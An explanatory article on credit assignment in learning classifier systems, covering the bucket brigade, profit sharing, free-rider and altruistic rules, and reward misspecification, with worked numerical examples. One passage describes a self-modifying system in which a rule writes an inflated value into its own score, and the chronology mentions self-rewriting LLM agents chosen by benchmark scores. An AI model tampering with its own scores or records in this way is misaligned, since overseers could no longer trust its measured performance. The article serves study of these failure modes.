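# Reward misspecification and the gap between local and global goals in self-modifying and evolutionary learning systems

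## What does it mean for the parts of a learning system to be paid for the wrong thing?

Some machine-learning programs consist of many small parts, which may be rules, short programs, or successive versions of one agent. Each part has a score that determines whether the program keeps, copies or deletes it, but the designer cares about how well the whole program does its task. Parts with high scores usually help with the task. But a part can sometimes raise its score without helping, or even while making the program perform worse, and then the program keeps and copies a part it would do better without.

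Much of the early evidence comes from learning classifier systems, which the computer scientist John Holland introduced in 1976. A classifier system is a program that learns a population of condition-action rules, scoring them by reward and breeding new ones with a genetic algorithm. The literature borrows terms from economics, so rules "bid", "pay" and "earn", but these words refer to arithmetic on stored numbers. To say that a rule gets paid for the wrong thing means only that the program raised a number when the designer would have preferred it not to.

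### Rules and the cycle that scores them

A rule, also called a classifier, has the form IF condition THEN action. The condition is a string of 0s, 1s and #s. A 0 or 1 must match the digit in the same place in the input, while # ("do not care") matches either. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) gives the example 1#1, which matches both 111 and 101. Each additional # doubles the number of inputs a condition covers. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) uses eight-digit inputs and three possible actions. There, the condition 00000##1 covers the binary forms of 1, 3, 5 and 7. With three symbols available in each of eight places, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible conditions, and with three actions there are 19,683 possible rules. Grefenstette's programs could hold at most 128 rules at a time, so they had to search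 among the possible rules.

Take an invented robot that must find a bowl of food on a floor with walls. Its input has three digits, which register whether food is in view, whether a wall stands directly ahead, and whether the bowl is within reach. Its program starts with three rules:

- 10# → drive forward
- #1# → turn left
- ##1 → eat

The program then runs through the same cycle again and again.

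1. Match. The program compares the input with every condition and collects the rules that fit. On the input 101 (food in view, no wall, bowl within reach), both "drive forward" and "eat" fit.
2. Compete. The robot cannot do both, so the program draws one rule at random, with odds that depend on strength. Strength is the number a rule carries as a running record of the payment it has received. In Grefenstette's simplified version each matching rule bids a fixed fraction of its strength, and its chance of acting is its bid divided by the sum of the bids. If "eat" has strength 60 and "drive forward" has 30, the robot eats two times out of three.
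3. Act. The robot carries out the action. In Holland's fuller design a rule can also post a message on an internal list, and other rules can match that message on the next cycle.
4. Receive reward. The environment returns a reward, or more often nothing, and the program adjusts the strengths.
5. Breed. From time to time a genetic algorithm replaces weak rules with new ones that it builds out of strong ones. Holland's first program did this after every ten rewards.

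A genetic algorithm is a search method that imitates breeding. It keeps a population of strings and gives each a fitness, a number that determines which strings are copied and which are deleted. It picks two parents, favoring strings with higher fitness, then cuts both at the same point and swaps the tails. Cutting the conditions 10##1 and 0#110 after the second symbol, for example, yields 10110 and 0###1. It also occasionally changes a symbol at random. In Holland's standard design, a rule's strength also serves as its fitness.

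Holland proved the schema theorem about this procedure. In Grefenstette's summary, the number of strings that share a given set of components should rise or fall at a rate proportional to how well that set has performed. Performance here means measured fitness, which is the only information the algorithm gets about the task, so it will spread whatever the fitness measure rewards. *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* makes the same dependence explicit, stating that the search for new rules works well only to the extent that the program accurately estimates the relative worth of existing rules.

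That estimate is the hard part. Credit assignment means deciding how much reward or blame each contributing part should get for a result, a problem Marvin Minsky described in 1961. Grefenstette illustrates it with chess, where the move that lost the game usually came earlier than the one just before checkmate and is often difficult to identify. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the robot. "Eat" acts at the moment of reward, but the robot would never have reached the bowl if "turn left" had not acted ten steps earlier.

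### Scoring single rules or whole rule sets

One way to avoid the problem is not to divide the credit at all. According to Brownlee's *Learning Classifier System*, Kenneth De Jong divided the field into the Michigan and Pittsburgh approaches, named after the universities where Holland and Stephen Smith worked.

In the Michigan approach, the whole population of rules is one agent. The rules compete for the right to act, each has its own strength, and the genetic algorithm breeds individual rules. In the Pittsburgh approach, the population is made up of complete rule lists, each a candidate agent. Smith's program LS-1 tried each list on several tasks, gave the whole list a single fitness, and bred lists with each other. For example, crossing (A, B, C, D, E) with (a, b, c, d, e) might produce (A, B, c, d, e) and (a, b, C, D, E). LS-1 learned maze tasks and played poker successfully against a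 version of an earlier poker program.

Only the Michigan approach has to split a reward among rules, so it is the only one in which a rule's own score can, in the full sense, drift away from the performance of the whole. Pittsburgh systems don't split the reward, but they have a different drawback. Grefenstette points out that LS-1 had no direct means of collecting knowledge about individual rules. A useless rule in a good list gets copied along with its neighbours, and the program has no way to distinguish them.

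Grefenstette compared the two on an artificial problem with 288 states, in which a program made eight moves and ended on a square worth between 0 and 1,000 points. Random play averaged 250. Two Michigan-style programs, which differed in how they rewarded their rules, averaged 468 and 632 at the end of training. An LS-1-style program averaged 724. His program RUDI, which bred whole lists but also kept strengths for the single rules inside them, reached 943. The comparison between the Michigan programs and the others was somewhat uneven, because the Michigan programs held at most 128 rules, while the others had 50 lists of 64 rules to breed from. Each figure is also an average of only five runs. Grefenstette called the Michigan results inconclusive because they depended on settings that few people had experience in tuning. RUDI's lead over the LS-1-style program is more informative. Scores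 for single rules carry information that a score for the whole list lacks, and that information is useful if the scores are accurate.

### Three places where things go wrong

Suppose the designer wants the robot to eat. A sensor already detects whether the bowl is within reach, so for convenience the designer gives the robot one point for every time step on which it is. Eating empties the bowl and stops the points. In a trial of 200 steps, a robot that reaches the bowl after ten steps collects one point if it eats at once and 190 if it never eats. Even if the program divides those 190 points among its rules with perfect fairness, it will still breed rules for staying next to food without eating.

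This is reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the designer wants and what the system-level reward or fitness function measures. The system-level reward is what the environment or an evaluator gives the system as a whole. Better credit assignment does not correct this mismatch and only gets the robot to its parking place sooner.

A milder case is ANIMAT, a simulated food-seeking creature that Stewart Wilson described in 1985. It moved on a grid, sensed the eight cells around it, and learned effective paths to food. But Wilson noticed that it had, in words that Bull quotes, "nothing which preferentially reinforces the most expeditious classifiers", so learning did not favor shorter paths. To fix this, he had each rule keep an estimate of the number of steps left before reward, and the program divided the rule's strength by that estimate when it chose an action. The original problem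 could be seen as a reward that left out speed or as a flaw in how credit reached the rules, because the boundary between the two is not always clear.

The designer now repairs the robot's reward, so that it gets 100 points for a meal and nothing otherwise. The program splits the 100 points equally among the rules that acted since the last meal. Suppose there is also a fourth rule, ### → flash the lamp, which fits every input. It acts in nearly every trial, wastes a step each time, and takes 25 of the 100 points. Without it, the robot would eat sooner and earn the same 100 points. The reward now measures what the designer wants, yet the lamp rule still gains strength, and the genetic algorithm starts to breed variants of it that take the place of useful rules.

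This is called local-global divergence, a mismatch between what raises one part's score and what raises the system-level reward. The lamp rule is a free rider, a part that collects credit for results it did not help to produce. Real classifier systems allow such rules. Lane (1992), in *Artificial Worlds and Economics*, explains that when a reward arrives, every rule whose action the program has just executed gets a share, whether or not the action had anything to do with the reward. He relies on statistics to separate the rules that contributed from those that did not over time. This partly works, because a rule that often acts on unrewarded occasions ends up with a lower average. But the lamp rule acts on rewarded and unrewarded occasions alike, so its average would settle near an ordinary share of the robot's reward, even though its contribution is zero or less.

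A rule's strength can also be far too high for reasons other than free riding. Grefenstette constructed a small example with seven rules, ten states and breeding switched off. The program used the bucket brigade, Holland's scheme in which an active rule passes its bid to the rules that were active just before it. At one point the program had to choose between rule R4, which led to a final reward of 0, and rule R5, which led to 300. After 1,000 trials R4 had a strength of 644 and R5 a strength of 300, so the program tended to choose R4. R4 drew its credit from the rule that followed it, and that rule earned 1,000 points in other circumstances. The program averaged 526 points where 650 were possible. Hayashi and Suematsu, in *Viewing Classifier Systems as Model Free Learning in POMDPs*, call the general difficulty the "rule strength vs rule set performance problem" and list it among the reasons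 researchers had come to find classifier systems disappointing.

In both faults, the program still computes the scores as the designer specified. Suppose instead that the strengths of the robot's rules are stored in memory that the rules can write to, and that random variation produces a rule that writes the number 9,999 into a certain cell. In most cells this does nothing of interest. But if the cell holds the rule's own strength, the rule wins almost every competition it enters from then on, the genetic algorithm copies it, and the robot stands still. The designer has described the task correctly, and the formula for dividing the reward may be faultless, but the rule's strength no longer records the reward it has received. Blind variation and copying are enough to cause this, without any intent to cheat.

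In Holland's classifier systems, as Lane describes them, a rule's action can change the environment or post a message, but it cannot change the rules' strengths, which serve as their scores. The danger of score tampering arises in self-modifying systems, which can change their own rules, code or learning procedure, and so can also change the scores or the code that computes them.

All three faults may look the same from the outside, since in each case the robot does not eat. The designer can often tell them apart by checking the total reward and the strengths of the rules. Under reward misspecification, the total reward is high but the robot still goes hungry. Under local-global divergence, the total is lower than it could be, while some useless rules grow strong. If a rule has written to the record, the strengths no longer match the payments actually made, and the designer will discover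 this only with a second log that the rules cannot write to.

### A short chronology

- 1978: Holland and Judith Reitman present CS-1, the first working classifier system, and test it on a maze with seven locations. Each rule carries a prediction of the reward it leads to, and the program sharply cuts predictions that prove too high. In 1980 Holland replaces the prediction with a single strength, a change that Bull, looking back, considers perhaps the most significant between the two designs.
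- 1983: Douglas Lenat publishes his account of EURISKO, a program whose rules of thumb can alter other rules of thumb, including the entries that hold their worth.
- 1987: Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis describes programs that learn to improve their own learning procedures, and artificial economies in which parts pass credit to one another without creating any.
- 1995: Wilson introduces XCS, a classifier system that bases a rule's fitness on how accurately it predicts reward, and no longer on how much reward it receives.
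- 1996 to 2000: Eric Baum, later with Igor Durdanovic, develops the Hayek machine, a market in which small programs bid for the right to act.
- 2025 and 2026: Several research groups build agents on large language models that rewrite their own code, and use benchmark scores to decide which versions to keep and build on.

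## How does the bucket brigade pay rules, and does the pay track usefulness?

Holland designed the bucket brigade so that reward would reach rules that act early, such as the robot's "turn left". The reward moves back one payment at a time over many repetitions, like buckets passed along a line of people at a fire. This lets the program reward early rules without logging every rule that acts and consulting the log when the reward comes.

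### The payments

In *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, Holland (1985) treats each rule as a middleman who buys from suppliers and sells to consumers. The program does four things on every time step.

1. It computes a bid for each rule whose condition fits a current message. The bid is c × specificity × strength. Specificity is the number of places in the condition that hold a 0 or a 1, and c is a constant well below 1, for example 1/8. The condition 1#1 has specificity 2, so a rule with that condition and a strength of 60 bids 1/8 × 2 × 60 = 15.
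2. It lets the highest bidders act and subtracts each winner's bid from its strength.
3. It splits each bid equally among the rules that sent the messages the winner responded to, which are the rules active one step earlier. If the winner responded only to the sensors, there is no rule to pay and the amount drops out of circulation.
4. If the environment gives a reward on this step, it divides the reward equally among all the active rules.

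Writing b for the bid fraction, c × specificity, the effect on a winning rule's strength S is:

new S = S − b × S + payments from the next rules + share of the reward

A rule therefore keeps its strength only if the rules after it pay it, on average, at least as much as it pays the rules before it. The same is true of those later rules, so a sequence can sustain itself only if it ends in reward. Holland concludes that a rule profits when it belongs to sequences that lead to reward, and that a rule which sends the right message without setting up the right situation eventually loses its strength.

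Without taxes, a rule that never wins would keep its starting strength forever, because it never pays. A US patent, *Method of controlling a classifier system*, lists three taxes. A head tax takes strength from every rule at intervals, a bid tax takes it from rules whose conditions are met, and a performance tax takes it from rules whose messages the program accepts for further processing.

### A chain of three rules

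In this example, three rules, A, B and C, always act in that order. Each has a bid fraction of 0.1 and a starting strength of 100. C receives a reward of 100 at the end of each episode (one run from start to reward). There are no taxes. A responds to the sensors, so no rule receives A's bid.

In the first episode, A pays 10 and gets 10 from B, B pays 10 and gets 10 from C, and C pays 10 and gets the reward. Only C gains, rising to 190. In the second episode, C bids 19, which raises B to 109. In the third, B bids 10.9, which gives A its first gain, of 0.9 points.

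| After episode | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |
| 5 | 108 | 173 | 469 |
| 10 | 163 | 338 | 686 |
| 20 | 391 | 647 | 891 |
| 50 | 899 | 970 | 995 |
| 100 | 998 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The strengths stop changing when every rule receives as much as it pays. C receives 100 points and pays a tenth of its strength, so its strength settles at 1,000. B pays a tenth of its own strength and receives a tenth of C's, so its strength is also 1,000, and the same reasoning applies to A. Every bid is then 100, and in each episode 100 points enter through C and leave through A. Grefenstette proved more generally that, at equilibrium, all the rules in a chain have equal strength if only the last one receives reward. He added that real programs are unlikely to reach equilibrium, because rewards vary and one rule may belong to several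 chains.

The early rules take a long time to get there. C passes 500 in the 6th episode, B in the 15th and A in the 25th. Holland acknowledged that credit needs on the order of n repetitions to reach a rule n steps back. He hoped that "bridging" rules would speed this up. A bridging rule stays active through the whole sequence, so it shares in the reward at the end and can pay the opening rule the next time the sequence runs.

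The delay matters because breeding can happen before the strengths settle. If a program breeds after every ten rewards, as Holland's first one did, C has a strength of 686 at the first breeding and A has 163. If strength serves as fitness, the genetic algorithm will favor C over A by about four to one, even though C can act only after A has acted.

Taxes also change the strength at which each rule settles. Suppose each rule loses 1 percent of its strength per episode on top of its bids. C then settles at 909, B at 826 and A at 751, because each step back multiplies the strength by 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. A rule ten steps before C would settle near 350. So a tax meant to clear out idle rules also weakens useful rules that act early.

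Holland included the specificity term on the broad assumption that a rule that requires more information is more likely to be relevant. But suppose two rules each earn 100 whenever they act, one with a bid fraction of 0.1 and the other, twice as specific, with 0.2. They settle at strengths of 1,000 and 500, and both bid 100. The more specific rule no longer has an advantage in the bidding, and the genetic algorithm favors the less specific one two to one. After the experiments in *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered*, Wilson advised against using specificity in the amounts deducted from strength. He also found that the bid competition did not improve performance, though he used a simplified system and warned that the standard one might behave differently.

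### Strength as a prediction

B's update can be rearranged as:

change in B's strength = 0.1 × (C's strength − B's strength)

In each episode, B's strength moves a tenth of the way toward C's. After the third episode B's strength is 125.2 and C's is 343.9, so the fourth episode adds 21.9 to B's. B's strength can be seen as a forecast of what B is about to receive. The program corrects this forecast by comparing it with the next rule's forecast, without waiting for the final reward.

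Researchers call this temporal-difference learning, and Richard Sutton set out its general theory in 1988. Schmidhuber (1989), in *A Local Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Feedforward and Recurrent Networks*, takes up Sutton's comparison with the bucket brigade and describes equilibrium as the point where predictions match reality. Grefenstette noticed that the methods Sutton analyzed keep a forecast for each state, while the bucket brigade keeps one for each rule, and a rule may cover many states. He thought this looked like an advantage, since there are usually too many states to keep a number for each. But using one forecast for many states also causes much of the bucket brigade's trouble.

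Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is closely related to the bucket brigade. It stores a number for each pair of state and action. After acting, the program moves that number toward the reward plus a discounted copy of the highest number stored for the next state. The bucket brigade instead passes back the strength of whichever rule won, which need not be the best, and its only discount comes from taxes. Wilson's ZCS, a simplified classifier system from 1994, is very similar to Q-learning. *On using ZCS in a Simulated Continuous Double-Auction Market* describes how ZCS pools the payments, discounts them and shares them equally among the rules behind the previous action. ZCS also taxes rules that matched the situation but proposed a different action from the one chosen.

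Q-learning is proven to converge if the program keeps a separate entry for each pair of state and action, goes on trying every pair indefinitely, and reduces its step size suitably. A full classifier system doesn't meet these conditions.

Competition between rules is one reason a rule's strength can fail to reflect its usefulness. If a rule has a strength of 1,000 and a better alternative enters with a strength of 100, a program that always picks the highest bidder may never try the alternative. Drawing winners at random in proportion to their bids avoids that problem, but the program then keeps choosing weaker rules. If two rules have strengths of 300 and 100 and bid the same fraction of their strength, the program will choose the weaker one a quarter of the time, even after the strengths have become exact. Goldberg (1990), in *Probability Matching, the Magnitude of Reinforcement, and Classifier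 System Bidding*, argued that simple bidding cannot produce the range of behavior needed for both predictable and chancy problems, and proposed bids that are sensitive to variance.

Generalization can also keep a rule's strength from tracking its usefulness, because all the states the rule covers share one strength even if they lead to quite different rewards. Meanwhile, the genetic algorithm keeps replacing rules, so the strengths that are supposed to converge belong to a changing population.

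Schmidhuber wrote in 1989 that nobody had yet proved that the bucket brigade must work as desired. He thought competition made both classifier systems and his own neural-network version hard to analyze.

### What has been proved since

*Bucket Brigade Convergence on Markov Chains* (Westerdale, 2022) eventually proved a theorem for a much simpler setting, which leaves out the rules, the competition and the breeding. The setting is a Markov chain, a process that moves at random among a finite number of states, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Every state must be reachable from every other. Each state holds some "cash" and, when the process visits it, passes a fraction ε of that cash to the state visited just before.

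Westerdale proves that the cash balances converge in probability as ε shrinks toward zero, whether quickly or slowly. In a running program ε stays fixed, so the balances fluctuate around the limit, staying closer to it when ε is smaller. The limiting balances also track usefulness, because a state's cash minus the average cash estimates how much payoff above the usual rate the process will collect from that state onward. In modern terms, the scheme is a special case of linear temporal-difference learning, TD(0).

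The version in the proof contains a correction that many classifier systems lack. If the chain A, B, C runs in a loop, A pays its bid to the C of the previous round, so no strength leaves the system and the total grows by 100 every round without limit. Westerdale's correction prevents this by crediting each state with only the difference between its payoff and the average payoff. The average in the loop is 33.3 per step, so A and B each lose 33.3 when they act and C gains 66.7. With bids still at a tenth of strength, C settles 667 points above A, and B settles halfway between them.

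Some designers use raw payoffs and remove the surplus in another way, for instance by taking the same amount from every state. Westerdale shows that this distorts the estimates whenever the average payoff is not zero and some states come up more often than others. A smaller step size does not reduce the error. Westerdale had assumed it would before he did the proof, and he called the finding "the really big shock". Using a running estimate of the average payoff largely corrects the distortion if the estimate is close to the true average.

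### Where the payments mislead

The 2022 proof does not cover rules that generalize, and an older example shows why it could not simply be extended to them. In *The Bucket Brigade is not Genetic* (Westerdale, 1985), a program must follow one of three fixed sequences: h-b-c, d-b-e or d-f-g. Only e earns a reward (10 points).

Rule b belongs to two of the sequences. If these occur equally often, b leads to e half the time, so its average value is 5 points, and the program passes that average back to whichever rule came before b. Rule h therefore receives 5 each time it acts, although no sequence beginning with h ever leads to reward. Rule d receives 5 when b follows it and nothing when f follows it, because g has nothing to pass back. If b and f follow d equally often, d receives 2.5 on average, although the reward that actually follows it averages 5. The program therefore strengthens h relative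 to d, even though d is the more useful rule.

Westerdale calls the bucket brigade a subgoal reward scheme. It pays a rule for creating a situation in which the next rule can act, at a rate that depends on how well the next rule usually does. If the next rule's condition is too broad, the earlier rule still gets paid for creating a situation in which the next rule can never lead to reward.

He also calls a reward scheme "safe" if the expected change in the program's average payoff is never negative, wherever the program starts. The bucket brigade fails this test. One of his alternative schemes rewards rules according to the payoff that actually followed them and makes deductions for the rules that were eligible to act at the time. This scheme is safe in the limit because its average effect is the same as that of breeding whole strings of rules in proportion to their payoff, an equivalence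 the bucket brigade lacks.

Westerdale (2024), in *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference*, gives the general formula. Let F be the frequency of a particular transition between two states, h the amount by which that transition is better than the average transition from the same starting state, and K the learning rate. If the program knew the true values, its average payoff would change at the rate

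K × Σ F × h²

where the sum runs over all transitions. This can't be negative, since every term contains a square. But the program has only its own estimates, written ĥ, and with these the rate becomes

K × Σ F × h × ĥ

which is negative if the estimates have the wrong sign often enough or by a large enough amount. The program then gets worse as it learns, and slower learning only makes it get worse more slowly.

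The 2024 paper also finds that, when the probabilities of choosing each rule stay fixed, the estimates converge to the values that would be correct if, after each rule acted, its outcome were replaced by a random draw from that rule's possible outcomes. In the example, this would erase the information about whether h or d came before b. When each rule leads to just one state, the redraw changes nothing and the bucket brigade's values are right. A lower learning rate reduces random error but has no effect on this bias.

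Westerdale still did not dismiss the scheme. In 1985 he left open whether the bucket brigade or its rivals were the "silly" ones, and in 1989 he published *A Defense of the Bucket Brigade*. Both the 1985 and the 2024 papers credit the bucket brigade with reducing noise. Suppose rule A always leads to rule T, after which a reward of 100 arrives at random half the time. A scheme that uses the actual outcome pulls A's strength toward 100 on some trials and toward 0 on others. The bucket brigade pulls it toward T's strength, which already averages over many trials. If both schemes express strength in units of reward, T's strength stays near 50, and A's strength fluctuates around 50 much less than under the other scheme. The bucket brigade therefore looks best where outcomes are noisy and each rule's condition groups situations that are in fact alike.

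### Paying every rule at the end of the episode

Grefenstette tested an alternative that does use the actual outcome. His profit-sharing plan is a modified version of the method in CS-1. The program waits for the reward and then updates every rule that acted during the episode:

new S = S − b × S + b × reward

With b at 0.1, a reward of 500 and a strength of 100, a rule pays 10, receives 50 and ends at 140. The gap between its strength and the reward shrinks by a tenth, from 400 to 360. The strength approaches an average of the rewards at the end of the rule's episodes, with recent rewards counting more. Early rules no longer have to wait for credit to pass along the chain. If A, B and C in the earlier chain each received 100 at the end of every episode, all three would pass 500 in the 6th episode.

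The improvement was large on Grefenstette's seven-rule example, where the bucket brigade had overrated R4, a rule that led to no reward. With profit sharing, R4's strength ended at 4 instead of 644, far below R5's. Once R4 was that weak, the rule that followed it almost never acted in the state where that next rule failed, and that rule's strength rose to 999. The program averaged 628 points, against 526 with the bucket brigade. Profit sharing also explains why the Michigan-style program that used it did better on the 288-state problem than the one that used the bucket brigade.

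With profit sharing, however, the designer has to decide where an episode begins and ends. In chess the natural choice is a whole game. But if captures also earn points, each capture ends an episode, and a rule that prepared the final win before the last capture gets no share of the win unless it acts again after that capture. Profit sharing also requires a list of the rules that acted, and it assumes that only one sequence of rules runs at a time. The bucket brigade suits programs in which many rules act in parallel, because each payment involves only neighboring rules. Profit sharing does nothing to stop free riders like the lamp rule.

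Some researchers combined the two kinds of payment. *Alternatives for Classifier System Credit Assignment* reports that a hybrid of the bucket brigade with backwards averaging and "chunking" of rules did better on simple mazes, in limited experiments. Grefenstette's RUDI kept two strengths for every rule. It used the profit-sharing strength to choose which rule should act and the bucket-brigade strength to sort each list of rules before breeding. Rules that act in sequence tend to end up with similar bucket-brigade strengths, so sorting placed them side by side and made crossover more likely to pass them on together. A version with profit sharing but no sorting averaged 791 on the 288-state problem, well short of RUDI's 943.

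## How can a rule earn credit without helping the system?

The bucket brigade and the profit-sharing plan both give a rule credit for being active at the right time, even if it contributes nothing. A rule can also make a reward possible but receive too little credit to survive. Researchers documented both faults, and several related ones, in strength-based classifier systems in the 1980s and early 1990s.

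Some of these faults come from credit assignment and others from the genetic algorithm. A designer can find out which by switching the genetic algorithm off, as Grefenstette did in his seven-rule example. If the strengths are still wrong with a fixed set of rules, credit assignment is at fault. The genetic algorithm also causes faults because it copies or deletes each rule according to that rule's strength, even when the task needs several different rules together.

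### Bystanders at the moment of reward

In Holland's full design, several rules can act on the same time step, and when a reward arrives the program divides it equally among them. For example, suppose a robot arm can lift a cup only if two fingers close at the same time. One rule closes the left finger, another closes the right, and a third switches on a lamp. All three rules fit the same input, and none blocks the others because they control different parts of the robot. A lift earns 100 points.

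Each rule receives 33.3 points per lift. With a bid fraction of 0.1, its strength settles at 333, where its bid equals its income. Without the lamp rule, the finger rules would receive 50 points each and settle at 500. The robot earns 100 points per lift with or without the lamp rule, but it would earn nothing if either finger rule were missing. The program therefore assigns the same strength to the lamp rule, which contributes nothing, as to the two finger rules, which are both indispensable.

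Credit assignment alone has produced this error, and with a fixed set of rules the robot would keep lifting cups. The harm begins when the system breeds new rules. If strength serves as fitness, the genetic algorithm chooses the lamp rule as a parent as often as it chooses either finger rule, and every copy of the lamp rule then takes its own share of the credit.

| Bystanders | Points per rule per lift | Final strength of each rule | Chance that a parent drawn from this group is a bystander |
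|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 500 | 0% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 333 | 33% |
| 2 | 25 | 250 | 50% |
| 8 | 10 | 100 | 80% |

Suppose the population also holds a rule that earns 30 points by itself in some other situation, which gives it a strength of 300. With one bystander, the finger rules are still stronger than this rule, but with two they are weaker. A program that deletes its weakest rules will then delete one of the four rules at 250, and half the time that will be a finger rule. When it is, the system loses 100 points per lift and keeps a rule worth 30. The surviving members of the group continue to give up their bids without any income and lose half their strength within seven attempts, so the bystanders disappear as well, but only after the robot has stopped lifting cups.

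Lane's statistical remedy helps if the bystander also acts when no reward comes. With one unrewarded occasion for each rewarded one, the lamp rule's average income is 16.7 points and its strength settles at 167, half that of the finger rules. But a bystander with the same condition as a finger rule will never have a lower average. Crossover can easily produce such a rule by joining the condition of a strong rule to the action of another.

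### Credit for messages and for favorable situations

Holland considered a rule that would "parasitize" another by sending it messages. In his example, rule C acts only if it receives a certain message and the environment is in a suitable state. Rule C₀ sends the message and brings about that state, while rule C₁ only sends the message. If C bids 100, C₀ receives 100 each time it acts. If the environment is suitable after one in five of C₁'s messages, C₁ receives an average of 20 per message, and its strength falls to a fifth of C₀'s. Holland concluded that a rule like C₁ eventually becomes too weak to compete.

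His argument requires C₀ and C₁ to act at different times. If they act on the same step, C₀ still prepares the environment, but both messages fit C's condition, so the program splits C's bid between them. C₁ ends up as strong as C₀, which loses half its income. This is the same situation as the lamp rule's, one step earlier in the chain. Holland mentioned it as a "more interesting case" but did not pursue it.

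A rule can also earn credit just because it applies in a situation where any action would lead to a high reward. Suppose rule M applies in situations X and Y, while rule N applies only in Y. In X, every available rule leads to 90 points. In Y, M leads to 10 points and N to 40. If M acts equally often in both situations, it averages 50 points, so a program that compares strengths will choose M over N in Y, even though N is better there. M's advantage comes entirely from X, where its action made no difference. M is an overgeneral rule, meaning that its condition covers some situations in which its action is right and others in which it is wrong.

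The rules that fit the current situation and compete to act are usually called the conflict set. Here the conflict sets of X and Y overlap, because M belongs to both. Westerdale dealt with this case in *A Reward Scheme for Production Systems with Overlapping Conflict Sets* (1986). His environment is a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. The program draws a rule from the conflict set with probability proportional to the rule's activation, a number assigned to it. That rule updates the program's memory and supplies the environment's next input. A reward scheme then adjusts the activations based on the payoff, with the aim of raising the average payoff per unit of time.

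Westerdale proved that one such scheme is, in the limit, generally biased toward improvement. The proof is an analog of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which relates the rate at which a population's average fitness rises to the variation in fitness within it.

One way to correct the problem in the example with M and N is to subtract from each payment the average payoff of the situation in which the rule acted. In X the average is 90, so M gains nothing there. In Y, if M and N are equally likely to act, the average is 25, so M loses 15 points and N gains 15. The program now ranks N above M in the one situation where the choice matters. But in Westerdale's model each selected rule supplies the environment's next input, so rules act one at a time. The guarantee therefore does not extend to the lamp rule, which acts alongside the rules that do the work.

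### Rules that lose strength by helping

Biologists call a behavior altruistic if it raises the fitness of others and lowers the animal's own. Westerdale used the word in the title of a 1987 paper, *Altruism in the Bucket Brigade*. In a classifier system, an altruistic rule raises the whole system's reward but loses strength itself, so the program eventually deletes it.

Lane describes a simple case in which three rules move a system from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4, where the reward arrives. Each rule responds only to the state of the world and not to another rule's message, so no rule passes its bid back to the one that acted before it. If each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its current strength each time it acts, the third rule reaches 686 after ten rewards of 100, while the first two drop to 35. Once the program deletes either of them, the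 system no longer reaches state 3, and the third rule stops earning rewards too.

The remedy is to link the rules with tags, which are short strings of symbols that one rule posts and the next requires. The third rule then passes its bid to the second, and the second passes its bid to the first.

A link doesn't help enough if the later rule's bid is too low. Suppose rules G and H compete in the same situation. G earns 60 points at once. H earns nothing directly, but it always leads to a situation in which rule K earns 200. K also applies in four other situations, where it earns nothing. If all five come up equally often, K averages 40 points per action and its bid settles near 40. H receives only that bid for making 200 points possible, so its own bid also settles near 40. A program that always picks the highest bidder will therefore choose G and collect 60 points when it could have had 200.

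In Westerdale's example with the sequences h-b-c and d-b-e, the credit that d lost went to h. A free rider can thus gain the same points that an altruistic rule loses, because the program credits the wrong rule.

These losses occur with a fixed set of rules, so they come from how the program assigns credit, and changing that can fix them. If the program credits H according to the reward that actually follows, as profit sharing does, H receives 200 and outbids G. However, this adds noise that the bucket brigade was good at averaging out.

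### Long chains

Passing credit back one rule at a time is slow, because credit needs about n repetitions to reach a rule n steps before the reward. Breeding makes this problem worse, because a chain earns nothing unless all its rules survive. Suppose each rule has a 95 percent chance of surviving each round of breeding. A chain of three rules then has an 86 percent chance of surviving one round intact and a 46 percent chance of surviving five. For a chain of ten, the figures are 60 percent and 8 percent. These figures assume that all rules are equally safe, but the early rules are the weakest while they wait for credit, so a new chain's real chances are lower. Profit sharing removes the wait, but the program can still delete a rule from the chain.

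Holland's bridging rules, such as a "going home" rule that stays active throughout a journey, also shorten the wait for credit. But a bridging rule earns credit as the lamp rule does, by being active when the reward arrives. The program cannot check whether the rule coordinates anything. The bridging rule also passes credit to the opening rule for sending the right message, whether or not the opening rule helped that time.

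Lane cites Riolo's *Bucket Brigade Performance* (1987), a study of long sequences of rules, among the evidence that classifier systems can maintain a chain of rules and extend it. Starting a chain was harder. According to Lane, later work by Robertson and Riolo suggested that chance alone is unlikely to produce tagged links fast enough to be useful.

Linking rules into chains required a special procedure, the Triggered Chaining Operator. It looks for a rule B that has just gained strength and a rule A that acted one step earlier, then adds copies of both, A′ and B′, to the population. A′ posts a tag that B′ requires before it can act. If A does prepare the way for B, B′ passes strength to A′ for doing so. If it doesn't, the extra requirement makes B′ less useful than B, and both copies should die out.

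This test works only if A sometimes acts without B following, or B sometimes acts without A before it. If A always acts just before B for some unrelated reason, B′ will have as many opportunities as B, and A′ will keep receiving credit it did not earn.

The original B benefits from A's work but gives A nothing, because it requires no message from A. Lane calls this free riding. B must exist before the operator can copy it, so it already has a high strength when B′ enters. As long as B wins, A receives nothing and weakens, and eventually B has fewer chances to earn its reward.

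One remedy is to multiply each rule's bid by its "support", the number of current messages that fit the rule's conditions. If B has a strength of 1,000, B′ has 600, and each bids a tenth of its strength, B would normally win by 100 to 60. But B responds only to one message, from the sensors, while B′ also responds to the tag from A′. With support included, B′ wins by 120 to 100, and A′ gets credit.

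Riolo tested this in 1989 on a network of 16 states in four levels, where only one state on the last level gave a reward. Without the chaining operator, the program learned to move from the third level to the rewarded state and almost nothing else. Riolo then added the operator, included support in the bidding, and let the program delete only rules that had bid on the current step. This restriction kept new rules created near the reward from displacing rules that matched only earlier states. The program now formed chains of rules from the first level to the reward, and Lane considers the evidence striking.

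The comparison, as Lane reports it, introduces all three changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from curbing free riders and how much from creating links. A path through four levels also takes only three moves, so the experiment is better evidence that chains can form than that they can become long.

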